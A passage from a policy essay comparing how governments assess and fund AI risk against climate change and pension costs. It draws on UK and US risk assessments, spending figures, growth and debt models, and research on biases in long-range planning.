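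The Government Office for Science concluded from this work that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". The team deliberately left out any action by the British government, so the finding describes what could happen if Britain did nothing. It includes no estimate of how likely that is. Each scenario also has a short outlook to 2040, which the team describes as much more uncertain.

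Even so, a government science office has now included loss of control over AI in scenarios meant for every department. The scenarios are a voluntary tool and not a statement of policy, so departments can ignore them, whereas net zero is a legal duty.

### American and European assessments

In 2022 the U.S. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now part of the U.S. Code. It requires an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of how likely such events are and how much harm they would do. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, but mostly did not provide numerical estimates.

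The result was *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change and supervolcanoes. This makes AI one of six hazards instead of one of 26. The assessment leaves out pensions and ageing because they are not expected to end civilisation, so it can be used to compare AI with climate change but not with pressures on the public finances.

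For every hazard, the researchers asked how it might unfold, how it might change over the next decade and what people could do about it. Besides deaths, they considered damage to ecosystems, social and economic breakdown, and the loss of basic human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. For AI, they included its power to worsen other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and the possibility that people lose control of their own future.

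Willis and colleagues did not rely on probabilities because the evidence for some hazards is too thin, and because the causes differ so much that a single number for each hazard would hide more than it revealed. Geologists can estimate that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years because past eruptions leave deposits. AI has no comparable record, and the team found little rigorous modelling to use instead.

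They therefore sorted the hazards by how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence was. They put AI in the group with weak evidence, along with extreme climate change and engineered pandemics. The floods and storms that warming makes worse were in the group with strong evidence. Ordinary climate damage is thus better understood than AI risk, but the worst climate outcomes are hard to assess for some of the same reasons as AI. The researchers recommend normal emergency planning where the evidence is good, and more research, scenarios and exercises where it is not.

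RAND's literature search gives a rough idea of how much academic attention each hazard had received. In September 2023, the team searched a large database for papers since 2013 on assessing catastrophic risks and found 251 on climate change, 178 on asteroids and comets, 114 on nuclear war, 108 on pandemics, 88 on AI and 16 on supervolcanoes. The counts are crude. For example, the asteroid search included every word beginning with "meteor", so it would also have picked up meteorology, and the AI search could include papers that only used machine learning to study something else. Still, climate change had nearly three times as many papers as AI, in a period that ended less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

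After the assessment, the Act also requires officials to add a strategy for looking after civilians to the federal emergency plans, test it in an exercise within a year and then report to Congress. These measures deal with the aftermath of a disaster, which suits an eruption better than a loss of control over AI. RAND's table of countermeasures lists several ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, such as human oversight and the ability to withdraw a faulty system, but marks response and recovery as "not applicable" because the possible outcomes are so uncertain.

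The emergency strategy could still help with some AI risks. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure fail together, possibly including energy, communications and water, and that the armed forces are too busy with a physical or cyber conflict to help. A very large AI-assisted cyberattack might have similar effects. A count of AI programmes could therefore miss some of the preparation for AI risks.

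RAND has since studied prevention separately. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts about which laws and policies might reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe.

The European Union's assessments resemble Britain's. The European Commission has published strategic foresight reports since 2020. The 2025 edition, *Resilience 2.0*, looks ahead to 2040 and covers technology, climate, security and demographic change together, without ranking them by expected harm.

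The EU has gone further in law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Paris Agreement has no penalties, but the EU also has binding climate laws and a price on carbon, so the difference doesn't mean that it takes AI more seriously than climate. The AI Act does show that a government can act on a risk without spending much public money, since the companies bear most of the cost.

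### How experts rank AI

Unlike these official assessments, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks risks. The Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, asks more than a thousand people from business, government, universities and other organisations to rate the severity of 33 risks over the next two and ten years.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
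| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity and collapse of ecosystems | 26 | 2 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
| Shortages of natural resources | Outside top 10 | 6 |

In the World Economic Forum's survey, AI climbs 25 places between the two-year and ten-year rankings, the largest rise of any risk. Over ten years it ranks just above resource shortages and well above government debt, which is 17th. The closest category to pensions, a lack of public infrastructure and social protection, ranks 20th over two years. The respondents partly support the claim, since they expect AI to do more harm than debt or scarce resources, but unlike Staniford, they don't rank it above climate change.

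The two-year result seems at odds with another question in the same survey, in which 4 per cent of respondents picked AI as the single top risk for 2026, placing it eighth. A small group with strong fears can raise a risk's ranking when each respondent has only one choice, but has much less effect on an average rating. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either see AI's harms as still distant or count them under other headings, such as war and misinformation.

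These ranks are also a weak guide to spending, because respondents judged how severe they expected a risk to be and did not have to consider how much of the harm another pound would prevent. The respondents are not especially gloomy about technology in general. Over the next decade, 18 per cent expect a calm or stable outlook for technological risks, a larger share than for the other kinds of risk.

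### The money

Spending on these risks differs much more than their rankings do. The figures below are for different years and places, and the AI figures are the least precise.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| British state pension | About £146 billion | 2025-26 |
| US Social Security | About $1.6 trillion | 2025 |
| Climate finance worldwide, public and private | About $1.9 trillion | 2023 |
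| Flood and coastal defence in England | £1.4 billion a year | Three years from April 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Per year |
| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | 2024 |
| Philanthropic grants for AI safety worldwide | Roughly $100 million | 2024 |

The global climate figure comes from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation that tracks climate investment. The flood figure is the yearly average of the £4.2 billion that the UK Government has promised over three years. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The philanthropic figure is a rough total of published grants. The largest share came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

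On these numbers, Britain spends about 2,200 times as much on the state pension as on its AI Security Institute. This ratio is almost useless for setting priorities. The pension moves money from taxpayers to retired people, so the country as a whole loses only the cost of running the system and any harm the taxes do to work and investment. Pension spending also does nothing to make future pensions more affordable. If the long-term problem is the rising bill, a more generous pension makes it worse.

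A fairer comparison would be with what governments spend on understanding and reducing that bill. The Office for Budget Responsibility costs several million pounds a year to run, and the AI Security Institute's budget is around ten times as large. The two do different jobs, and testing AI models takes expensive computers and specialist staff. But the comparison counts against the idea that Britain pays for long-range thinking about pensions and not about AI.

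Most climate finance buys things people would need anyway, such as power stations, electricity grids and vehicles. Suppose a wind farm costs £100 million over its lifetime and a gas plant producing the same electricity would cost £90 million, including fuel. Tracked climate finance includes the full price of building the wind farm, but the extra cost of avoiding emissions is only £10 million. If the wind farm is cheaper than gas, the extra cost is negative. Private investors provide about half of global climate finance and expect a return. Only a few per cent of the global total goes on adapting to a warmer climate, which is closer to what most people mean by spending on protection.

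The AI total has the opposite problem, because it leaves out most private work. AI companies employ many safety researchers but do not publish comparable accounts of what they cost, and such accounts would be hard to produce. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product, and protecting a model from theft benefits both the public and shareholders, so a company could reasonably count all of this work as safety, or very little of it.

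Philanthropic spending may also change quickly. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion for health and for what it calls AI resilience, with no fixed timetable. One per cent of that, spent on AI safety in a single year, would be more than double the philanthropic total for 2024. Some people would hesitate to count this money as independent, since its value depends on an AI company's success.

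The result also depends on which information technology risks are counted. They include cyberattacks, and Britain's 2022 cyber strategy came with £2.6 billion over three years for cyber security and replacing old government computer systems. That is nearly £900 million a year, more than half of planned spending on flood defence. The case that governments neglect information technology risks in general is therefore fairly weak. It is stronger for loss of control over advanced AI, where public budgets are in the tens of millions.

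Whether AI risk gets too little weight depends on what the next pound would achieve, so a small budget alone doesn't prove it. Flood engineers can roughly estimate what extra money would achieve. The British government spent £2.65 billion on flood defence in the two years to March 2026 and expected this to better protect more than 52,000 properties, or about one for every £51,000. The true cost per property is lower, because some of that money maintains existing defences. Nobody has a similar figure for the AI Security Institute, because its staff can count the models they test and the flaws they find but not any disasters their work prevents.

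## Do long-range projections leave AI out?

The main pension and debt projections include AI, but only as a small rise in productivity. Climate pathways cover a much wider range of economic growth but do not model AI separately. None of these projections allows for transformative AI, which supports part of the argument that AI is a missing variable. But including transformative AI would change a pension plan's conclusions less than one might expect.

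### How AI enters a budget projection

The Congressional Budget Office estimates how much the American economy can produce with a version of the growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. As CBO (2025) sets out, the main inputs are the labour force, the stock of capital, and total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy combines the other two. In the standard version of the model:

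growth in output = growth in total factor productivity + *α* × growth in capital + (1 − *α*) × growth in labour

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, usually a third or a little more. AI can raise output in this model through investment in data centres or greater efficiency. It cannot add to the labour force, however capable it becomes, because only people count as labour.

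In February 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) adjusted its baseline for AI for the first time, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. CBO added 0.1 percentage points to projected annual growth in total factor productivity over the next decade, according to *How will AI impact the federal budget* by the think tank Third Way. That comes to about 1 per cent more output after ten years.

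Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quotes CBO's explanation, which concerns "generative AI applications currently in production". CBO expects gradual effects because businesses usually take years to build such tools into their work. The forecast uses economic developments up to 3 December 2025, so it does not account for later models. But Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reports that CBO lists growth from AI among the forecast's key uncertainties.

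The Trump administration is far more optimistic. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects that the economy will grow by 3.0 per cent a year over the 11-year budget period. CBO projects only 1.8 per cent, including the effects of AI, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026). After ten years, the economy would be about 12 per cent larger at the White House's rate than at CBO's. Gains from AI appear to be a significant part of the administration's reasoning, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), which cites research putting AI's contribution at 0.9 percentage points a year. Officials can therefore give AI too much weight as well as too little, and the Trump administration may already be relying on it too much.

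In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) assumes that output per hour will grow by 1.0 per cent in 2030-31 and by 1.5 per cent a year from about 2040, an average of 1.4 per cent over 50 years. Total factor productivity accounts for 1 percentage point of the long-run rate, and the rest comes from workers having more equipment, buildings and infrastructure. The OBR's central estimate is that AI could add 0.2 percentage points a year over the next decade, within a range from less than 0.1 to 0.8.

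The OBR also has a higher productivity scenario, partly to allow for a larger effect from AI. It assumes that output per hour grows 0.4 points a year faster than in the baseline, which makes the economy almost 17 per cent larger by 2075-76. The OBR based this scenario on the decades before the 2008 financial crisis. British productivity grew much faster between 1946 and 1973, at 3.8 per cent a year, but the OBR considers the conditions of post-war recovery too unusual to use. Its most optimistic scenario is therefore a return to the growth of the 1980s and 1990s. The pessimistic scenario is much further from the baseline, with growth 1.2 points a year slower and an economy around 35 per cent smaller. The OBR's caution is understandable after 17 years of weak growth, but its scenarios allow for little extra growth if AI becomes able to do most kinds of work.

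### What an extra point of growth does to debt

At 1.4 per cent a year, output per worker doubles in 50 years. At 2.4 per cent, which is slightly above what the OBR's highest estimate for AI would imply, it rises 3.3-fold. The effect on government debt depends on the interest rate as well:

*d*₁ = *d*₀ × (1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*) − *s*

In this equation, *d*₀ is this year's debt as a share of national income and *d*₁ is next year's. The interest rate is *r*, economic growth is *g*, and *s* is the primary surplus, meaning revenue minus non-interest spending. A primary deficit makes *s* negative, which adds to the debt.

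For example, a country with a stable workforce might have debt of 100 per cent of national income and a real interest rate of 2 per cent. If its economy grows by 1.4 per cent and it runs a primary deficit of 2 per cent of national income, next year's debt is 100 × 1.02/1.014 + 2, or 102.6 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for 50 years.

| Growth | Real interest rate | Debt after 50 years, primary budget balanced | Debt after 50 years, primary deficit of 2% |
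|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 2% | 134% | 250% |
| 2.4% | 2% | 82% | 173% |
| 2.4% | 3% | 134% | 250% |

An extra percentage point of growth makes a great difference if interest rates don't change, and almost none if they also rise by a point. Rates may well rise, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save, and businesses borrow more when new technology gives them more to invest in. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives faster productivity growth as one reason American interest rates will stay above their average for the past decade.

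In the OBR's higher productivity scenario, which leaves interest rates unchanged, debt reaches about 180 per cent of national income in 2075-76, compared with 300 per cent in the baseline. Most of the improvement depends on the assumption that pensions, welfare and public sector pay keep up with earnings as the economy grows faster, but ministers hold much other spending to the amounts in the baseline. When the OBR instead kept total spending at the same share of national income as in the baseline, debt ended up only slightly lower. British governments have mostly spent between 35 and 45 per cent of national income since the war, whether the economy was doing well or badly, so the less favourable result may be closer to what would happen.

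### Why growth may not pay for pensions

Pensions tend to rise with the wages that pay for them. If each pension is a fixed fraction of average earnings, the pension bill as a share of national income is:

(pensioners per worker) × (pension as a share of average earnings) × (earnings as a share of national income)

Economic growth does not change the share of national income spent on pensions if pensions rise in line with earnings and earnings stay the same share of national income. Suppose a country has 50 pensioners for every 100 workers, a pension worth a quarter of average earnings, and earnings that make up 40 per cent of national income. Pensions then cost 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 5 per cent, of national income. If ageing raises the number of pensioners to 75 for every 100 workers, the cost rises to 7.5 per cent, whether incomes have doubled or risen tenfold.

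Faster growth still helps in Britain, because the triple lock costs more than a link to earnings only when earnings grow slowly. If AI raised wages quickly every year, this extra cost would arise less often. A richer country could also afford to let pensions fall behind wages while still raising what pensioners can buy, but that would be a change of policy, which a government could also make without AI.

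AI's effect on the public finances may depend as much on which sectors become more productive as on how much productivity rises. AI could help most directly with health spending. In the OBR's scenario without extra cost pressures in health care, debt reaches about 190 per cent of national income, almost the same as when productivity grows faster across the whole economy. AI that made offices more productive but left hospitals much as they are could add to those cost pressures, since hospitals would have to match the higher pay available elsewhere.

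Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) modelled the American budget over ten years in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* and found that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 to 2 per cent of national income. But AI might also help people live longer and collect more benefits, put people out of work, move income from wages to profits, raise interest rates, and start an arms race that adds to defence spending. Together these effects could cancel more than half of the improvement. Growth still mattered more than any other assumption in the model, so the small AI adjustment in CBO's baseline is worth debating even if AI would not balance the budget.

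### When income moves from wages to profits

Governments tax wages more heavily than profits. In Britain, the OBR calculates that the average tax rate over its projection is 46 per cent on wages and salaries and 27 per cent on profits. If AI moves £100 of income from workers to shareholders, the Treasury loses about £19.

It is unclear whether AI will do this. The OBR uses a framework from the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which AI affects labour's share of income in three ways. AI that replaces workers reduces the share. AI that makes workers more productive raises both wages and profits, so the share could rise or fall. New jobs that need people increase it. The OBR estimates that over the next ten years AI could replace work done by around 10 per cent of the British labour force and assist another 30 per cent. Labour's share has stayed near 55 per cent since the mid-1980s, even as computers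 and the internet spread, and the baseline assumes it will remain stable.

To show the risk, the OBR modelled a fall in wages and salaries from 40 per cent of national income to 20 per cent by 2075-76. This would move 20 per cent of national income from a tax rate of 46 per cent to one of 27 per cent, reducing tax revenue by 3.8 per cent of national income, from 38 per cent to a little over 34 per cent.

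This is a drastic assumption for an official fiscal watchdog, but the OBR also assumed no extra growth. That isolates the tax effect, though it would be odd if AI took over so much work without making the economy larger. An economy about 11 per cent larger would make up the lost revenue. If the fall in the wage share came with the OBR's higher productivity scenario, in which the economy is almost 17 per cent larger, revenue would be about 5 per cent above the baseline in real terms. Public spending would probably rise too, so the extra revenue would not restore the budget, but the tax loss looks more manageable once growth is included.

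The effect on the pension bill would depend on how the wage share fell. If everyone kept their jobs but wages lagged far behind output, a pension linked to earnings would become cheaper relative to national income, although the triple lock would still raise it by at least 2.5 per cent a year. If half of workers lost their jobs while the others' wages kept pace with the economy, average earnings would keep pace too, because they count only people in work. Pensions would then cost as much as before relative to national income, and far fewer people would be paying tax on wages.

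In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood look further ahead, to AI that can do virtually all valuable work. They argue that the tax system would have to change in two stages. While people still consume most of what the economy produces, governments could replace lost taxes on wages with taxes on consumption. Later, autonomous AI systems might use a growing share of output, for example to build more computers. Human consumption would then also become too small a tax base, and governments would need to tax the AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI systems to harvesting a growing resource, where taking more now leaves less to grow, so the right tax rate depends on how patient people are.

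Such a tax would be hard to collect if the systems and their owners were abroad. The OBR mentions this risk for AI profits in general. Britain could lose taxable wages to AI while another country taxed most of the gains.

### Explosive growth and the bottleneck objection

Solow's model rules out very fast growth almost by construction. A country can keep buying machines, but without more people to operate them, each new machine adds less. Explosive-growth models drop this limit by assuming that AI can do every job a person can. Companies could then spend their profits on computers and robots that work as additional staff, and these would produce the profits to buy more. Some of these machines would do research that improves the technology, so each doubling of the economy could take less time than the one before.

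In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If output *Y* starts at 1 and initially grows at 3 per cent a year, then after *t* years *Y* = 1/(1 − 0.03*t*). The first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8 and the one after that about 4. After about 33 years the formula gives infinite output. Real output can't be infinite, so the sensible interpretation is that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

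The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that population had followed a similar pattern for most of human history. More people had more ideas, better technology fed more people, and growth sped up. The pattern ended when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, since a company can turn higher income into more computers much faster than a society can raise more researchers. But the historical evidence is weak because figures for ancient populations are largely guesswork.

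In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as the world economy growing by 30 per cent a year, and judged it plausible this century. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They considered explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought nobody could be very confident of it.

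The main objection from economists is that production depends on its slowest essential parts, as Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in a 2017 paper on AI and growth. For example, machines made farmers far more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so farming became a small part of the economy and further improvements now hardly affect total growth.

To see how strong the limit can be, suppose the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions and AI speeds up a share *a* of present working time by a factor of *x*. Workers then move to the remaining tasks, and output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a* + *a*/*x*).

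| Share of work that AI speeds up | Output if AI does it 10 times faster | Output if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Further improvement in AI at the tasks it already does matters little in the first row and a great deal in the last. Fixed proportions are a harsh assumption, because businesses and customers usually switch to whatever has become cheap. Wages would also rise sharply for tasks that still need people, encouraging firms to automate those next. But some delays have little to do with labour. A medical trial takes time even if AI designs the drug in a day, and a power station needs a site and a permit.

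Estimates differ so much for the same reason. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu calculated that businesses would profitably use AI for about 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks within ten years and save roughly 14 per cent of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade. The share of tasks now looks too low, because it reflects what AI could do when Acemoglu first published the estimate in 2024, and leading models can now complete much longer tasks.

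The OBR's scenarios may be too narrow even if a strong bottleneck prevents AI from causing explosive growth. If AI fully automated half of all work, output per worker would only double. Spread over 50 years, that would still add 1.4 percentage points a year to growth, which is as much as all the productivity growth in the OBR's baseline and well above its highest estimate for AI.

### Climate pathways

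Climate modellers allow for a wider range of growth rates. In the original version of the shared socioeconomic pathways, average income roughly doubles between 2010 and 2100 in the storyline with rival nations, which implies growth of a little under 1 per cent a year. It rises about 14-fold in the storyline with fast growth on fossil fuels, or about 3 per cent a year. The storyline that continues past trends has growth of about 2 per cent a year. At Davidson's 30 per cent a year, the world economy would grow nearly 14-fold in a decade.

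Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked experts on economic growth for their forecasts in 2018. The central estimate was per-person growth of 2.1 per cent a year up to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, growth has roughly a one in five chance of exceeding the fastest pathway. The three researchers thought existing forecasts understated the uncertainty, for American social insurance as well as for climate.

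Faster growth would make climate targets harder to meet unless technology also became cleaner. Emissions equal output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. If the economy grew at 3 per cent a year, after 50 years it would be about 63 per cent larger than at 2 per cent growth, and emissions per unit would have to be 39 per cent lower to keep total emissions the same. At net zero, faster growth largely stops making targets harder to meet, because net emissions per unit are already zero, though a larger economy still needs more clean energy.

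AI could help with that too. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double the 2024 amount but less than 3 per cent of the world total. It also estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035, far more than data centres would emit. Nicholas Stern and colleagues calculated in the same year that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035 in electricity, food and road transport. These savings depend on companies and governments using AI for this purpose, and cheaper energy may lead people to use more of it.

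All of this treats AI as a useful tool in an economy much like today's. Transformative AI would make emissions in the second half of the century more uncertain than the pathways suggest, in both directions. The case for cutting emissions now would change less, since carbon dioxide already released keeps the planet warm however rich people become. Very rapid growth might make removing that carbon dioxide affordable, but a government that waited for this would be relying on the technology to arrive in time.

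### The case for a cautious baseline

Forecasters have good reasons to keep speculation out of a baseline. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law (CBO 2026), and Congress uses the results to judge what new laws would cost. Including a large boost from AI would make existing deficits look smaller and encourage politicians to spend money that might never arrive. Even with the present adjustment for AI, CSIS worries that politicians may count on AI gains to offset the damage from tariffs and lower immigration. If the gains don't appear, those policies will cost more than expected.

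The OBR's record supports caution. For years after the financial crisis, its forecasts of a recovery in productivity growth were too optimistic, and it lowered its medium-term assumption again in November 2025. Adding a large boost from new technology in 2010 would have made the forecasts worse.

But a correct forecast for the middle of the range can still be a poor guide to risk. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that output per worker grows by 1.4 per cent a year for 50 years, and a 10 per cent chance that it grows by 5 per cent. Output per worker doubles in the middle case, but the average across both cases, weighted by probability, almost triples because the unlikely increase is so much larger. A 10 per cent chance of disaster would also leave the middle forecast unchanged, although it might account for most of the expected harm.

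The OBR can deal with this through scenarios, without changing its baseline. It already has one in which a major economic shock every nine years adds around 10 per cent of national income to the debt each time. It could build a similar scenario for AI that combines much faster growth with higher interest rates, fewer jobs and a smaller share of income going to wages. At present it models faster growth and a falling wage share separately. Harris and colleagues combined several of these effects for the United States over ten years, so the work is feasible. The Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy scenario, which has high unemployment and profits flowing abroad, would be a natural starting point for a British version.

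## Why might planners overlook a fast-moving technology?

The Office for Budget Responsibility has no scenario for transformative AI, and Britain's analysis of chronic risks leaves out loss of human control over AI. These gaps could come from bias, or from officials sensibly waiting for better evidence. But many of the proposed biases would make governments neglect any distant danger, so they can't explain why AI would get less weight than climate change or pensions.

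### The four failures in the Oxford brief

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) gives four reasons to expect that too little will be done about dangerous new technologies. The paper covers engineered pathogens and geoengineering as well as AI. The institute was an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed.

1. Safety is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and prevents £20 billion of expected harm worldwide. A country with 3 per cent of the world economy might gain only £600 million, so it would not pay for the measure alone.
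2. There is no past event to learn from. People tend to notice a risk after something similar has happened, and trial and error is no use if the first error is a global catastrophe.
3. Regulation has concentrated costs and dispersed benefits. A few companies have strong reasons to lobby against a rule, while the people it protects may never notice that it worked.
4. Future people have no vote, and short election cycles give politicians little reason to act for them.

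Three of these reasons apply equally to climate change. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets a small share of the benefit. Oil and coal companies lobby against rules that would bring a small benefit to each of billions of people. Many of the people who will live with the warming of 2100 have not been born. These reasons therefore help explain why planners neglect the future, but not why they neglect AI in particular.

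Planners may give AI less weight than the slower problems because it has no comparable past event. People have lived through floods and heatwaves, and Greece cut its pensions sharply after 2010, but no AI system has caused a global catastrophe. Spending within information technology fits this explanation. Cyberattacks have many precedents, such as the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, and Britain has a large cyber security budget. Loss of control over AI has no precedent on that scale and gets far less money. However, past events are also evidence of risk, so a sensible planner would also spend more on risks with precedents.

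The public good problem may also be different for AI. The Future of Humanity Institute warned that for some threats, a single country could cause severe problems by refusing to comply. One careless developer of a dangerous AI system might undo everyone else's precautions, whereas a small country that ignores a climate agreement adds only slightly to warming. But only a few companies in a few countries can build the most capable systems, so a useful agreement would need fewer parties.

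### Short-sighted politics

Düvel and Schmidt (2026) argue that democracies handle long-term problems badly because lawmakers typically represent the people who can vote now. *Governing for the End of the Month*, a paper for the United Nations University (Chalali, 2026), also blames tight budgets and the constant need to manage crises.

Political short-sightedness is a poor explanation for neglect of AI. If AI becomes transformative around 2030, it will affect today's voters, perhaps while today's ministers are still in office. A politician who cared only about the next few years should then worry more about AI than about pension costs in 2075. Short-sightedness would explain the neglect only if politicians thought the danger was distant or expected no credit for preventing it.

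Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing the year 2000 computer bug because it had a fixed date and engineers knew how to fix it. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the warnings had been exaggerated. Governments can therefore prepare for an information technology risk, but if they succeed, voters may think the work was unnecessary.

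How short-sighted a democracy is also depends on its institutions. Ojanen's *Tackling Presentist Bias* treats political short-termism as dependent on pressures such as electoral cycles and volatility, and gives climate change, pensions and emerging technologies as examples of the same bias. Koskimaa and Rapeli's *Advancing Future-Orientation in Policymaking* uses the case of Finland to argue that parties, interest groups and civil servants can together plan beyond the next election. But even Finland has what the Long-term governance hub's *Towards Long-Term Governance* calls an "impact gap" between what officials know about possible futures and what governments decide.

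### A preference for numbers

Pension planners can give ministers figures for most questions, while AI specialists often disagree about whether a figure means much. This difference may affect decisions even when the figures deserve no extra weight. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang et al. (2024) ran 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 people made choices about hiring, donations and public policy. Each choice involved a trade-off, such as between an employee more likely to earn promotion and one more likely to stay. The researchers gave one quality as a number and described the other in words or pictures, and they varied which was which. People shifted towards the option that was better on the quality given as a number.

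Chang et al. say this happens because numbers seem easier to compare. The effect was more common among people who felt comfortable with numbers, which is worrying because finance ministries employ many such people.

Planners' preference for numbers could well put AI at a disadvantage. An official might have to compare a projected pension bill of 9 per cent of national income with a warning that people could lose control of AI. But AI and climate change both include some harms that planners can measure and some that they can't. The Office for Budget Responsibility has estimated how much work AI might replace, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for the most extreme effects of warming. The preference for numbers therefore explains neglect of catastrophes better than it explains neglect of AI as a whole.

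### Misjudging exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria studied how people extend a series that grows exponentially. Two years later Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, illustrated the problem with an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. If the growth continues, the index reaches 22,026 five years later. Most people in the 1975 study answered as if they had used only about a fifth of the true exponent. Here that would give:

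148 × *e*^(0.2 × 5) ≈ 400

With graphs, people typically used only 4 per cent of the exponent, which would give about 180.

Timmers and Wagenaar then showed 35 Dutch students shrinking series, such as the land available per person as a population grows. About a quarter now extended the series correctly, and the typical student's estimate reflected more than half of the exponent. By the same logic, officials might understand AI progress better from the falling cost of a task than from the rising number of tasks AI can do.

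Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested 227 students of subjects such as law and medicine at Swiss universities in March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. The students were told that a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease and had to estimate, without a calculator, how many it would have after 30 days. One group saw the daily growth rate and the other saw the equivalent doubling time.

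| Information given | Correct answer | Median guess | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 26% a day | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| Grows by 9% a day | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | About 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |

Participants knew about the bias but still showed it. More than 80 per cent of each group thought that most other participants had guessed too low.

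Exponential growth bias also affects slow problems. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (2019) describes how people underestimate the growth of savings, and Dutt and Gonzalez (2011) describe a related error about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But the error is much larger when growth is fast. Output per worker growing at 1.4 per cent a year doubles in 50 years, while someone who added the first year's increase 50 times would expect a rise of 70 per cent. The task lengths that the Government Office for Science cites imply a doubling roughly every three months. At that rate, task length rises 256-fold in two years, while adding the first three months' increase eight times gives only a ninefold rise. Even with the longer doubling time of seven months in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), task length rises about 11-fold over two years, while the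 straight-line estimate is about fourfold.

Planners usually make projections with spreadsheets, which compound growth correctly, but intuition can still affect which growth rate they choose and whether ministers find the result plausible. It can also affect public support for action, as a study from the pandemic suggests. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that people underestimated the growth in cases over the previous five days by about 46 per cent, and that correcting the mistake made them more willing to support restrictions.

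An exponential trend can also end. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the data on task lengths and found that the fastest growth was already over. Models have kept improving quickly since then, so that result now looks doubtful. But the paper is still right that a short run of data can fit several curves that give very different forecasts.

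There is better evidence about people who forecast for a living. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and subject experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

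In the same tournament, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The typical superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the typical expert expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. This looks like evidence that people underestimate AI in particular, but both errors could make planners complacent. They may prepare too late for AI's dangers if they underestimate its progress, and cut emissions too slowly if they expect too much of carbon removal.

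### Departments, lobbies and growth

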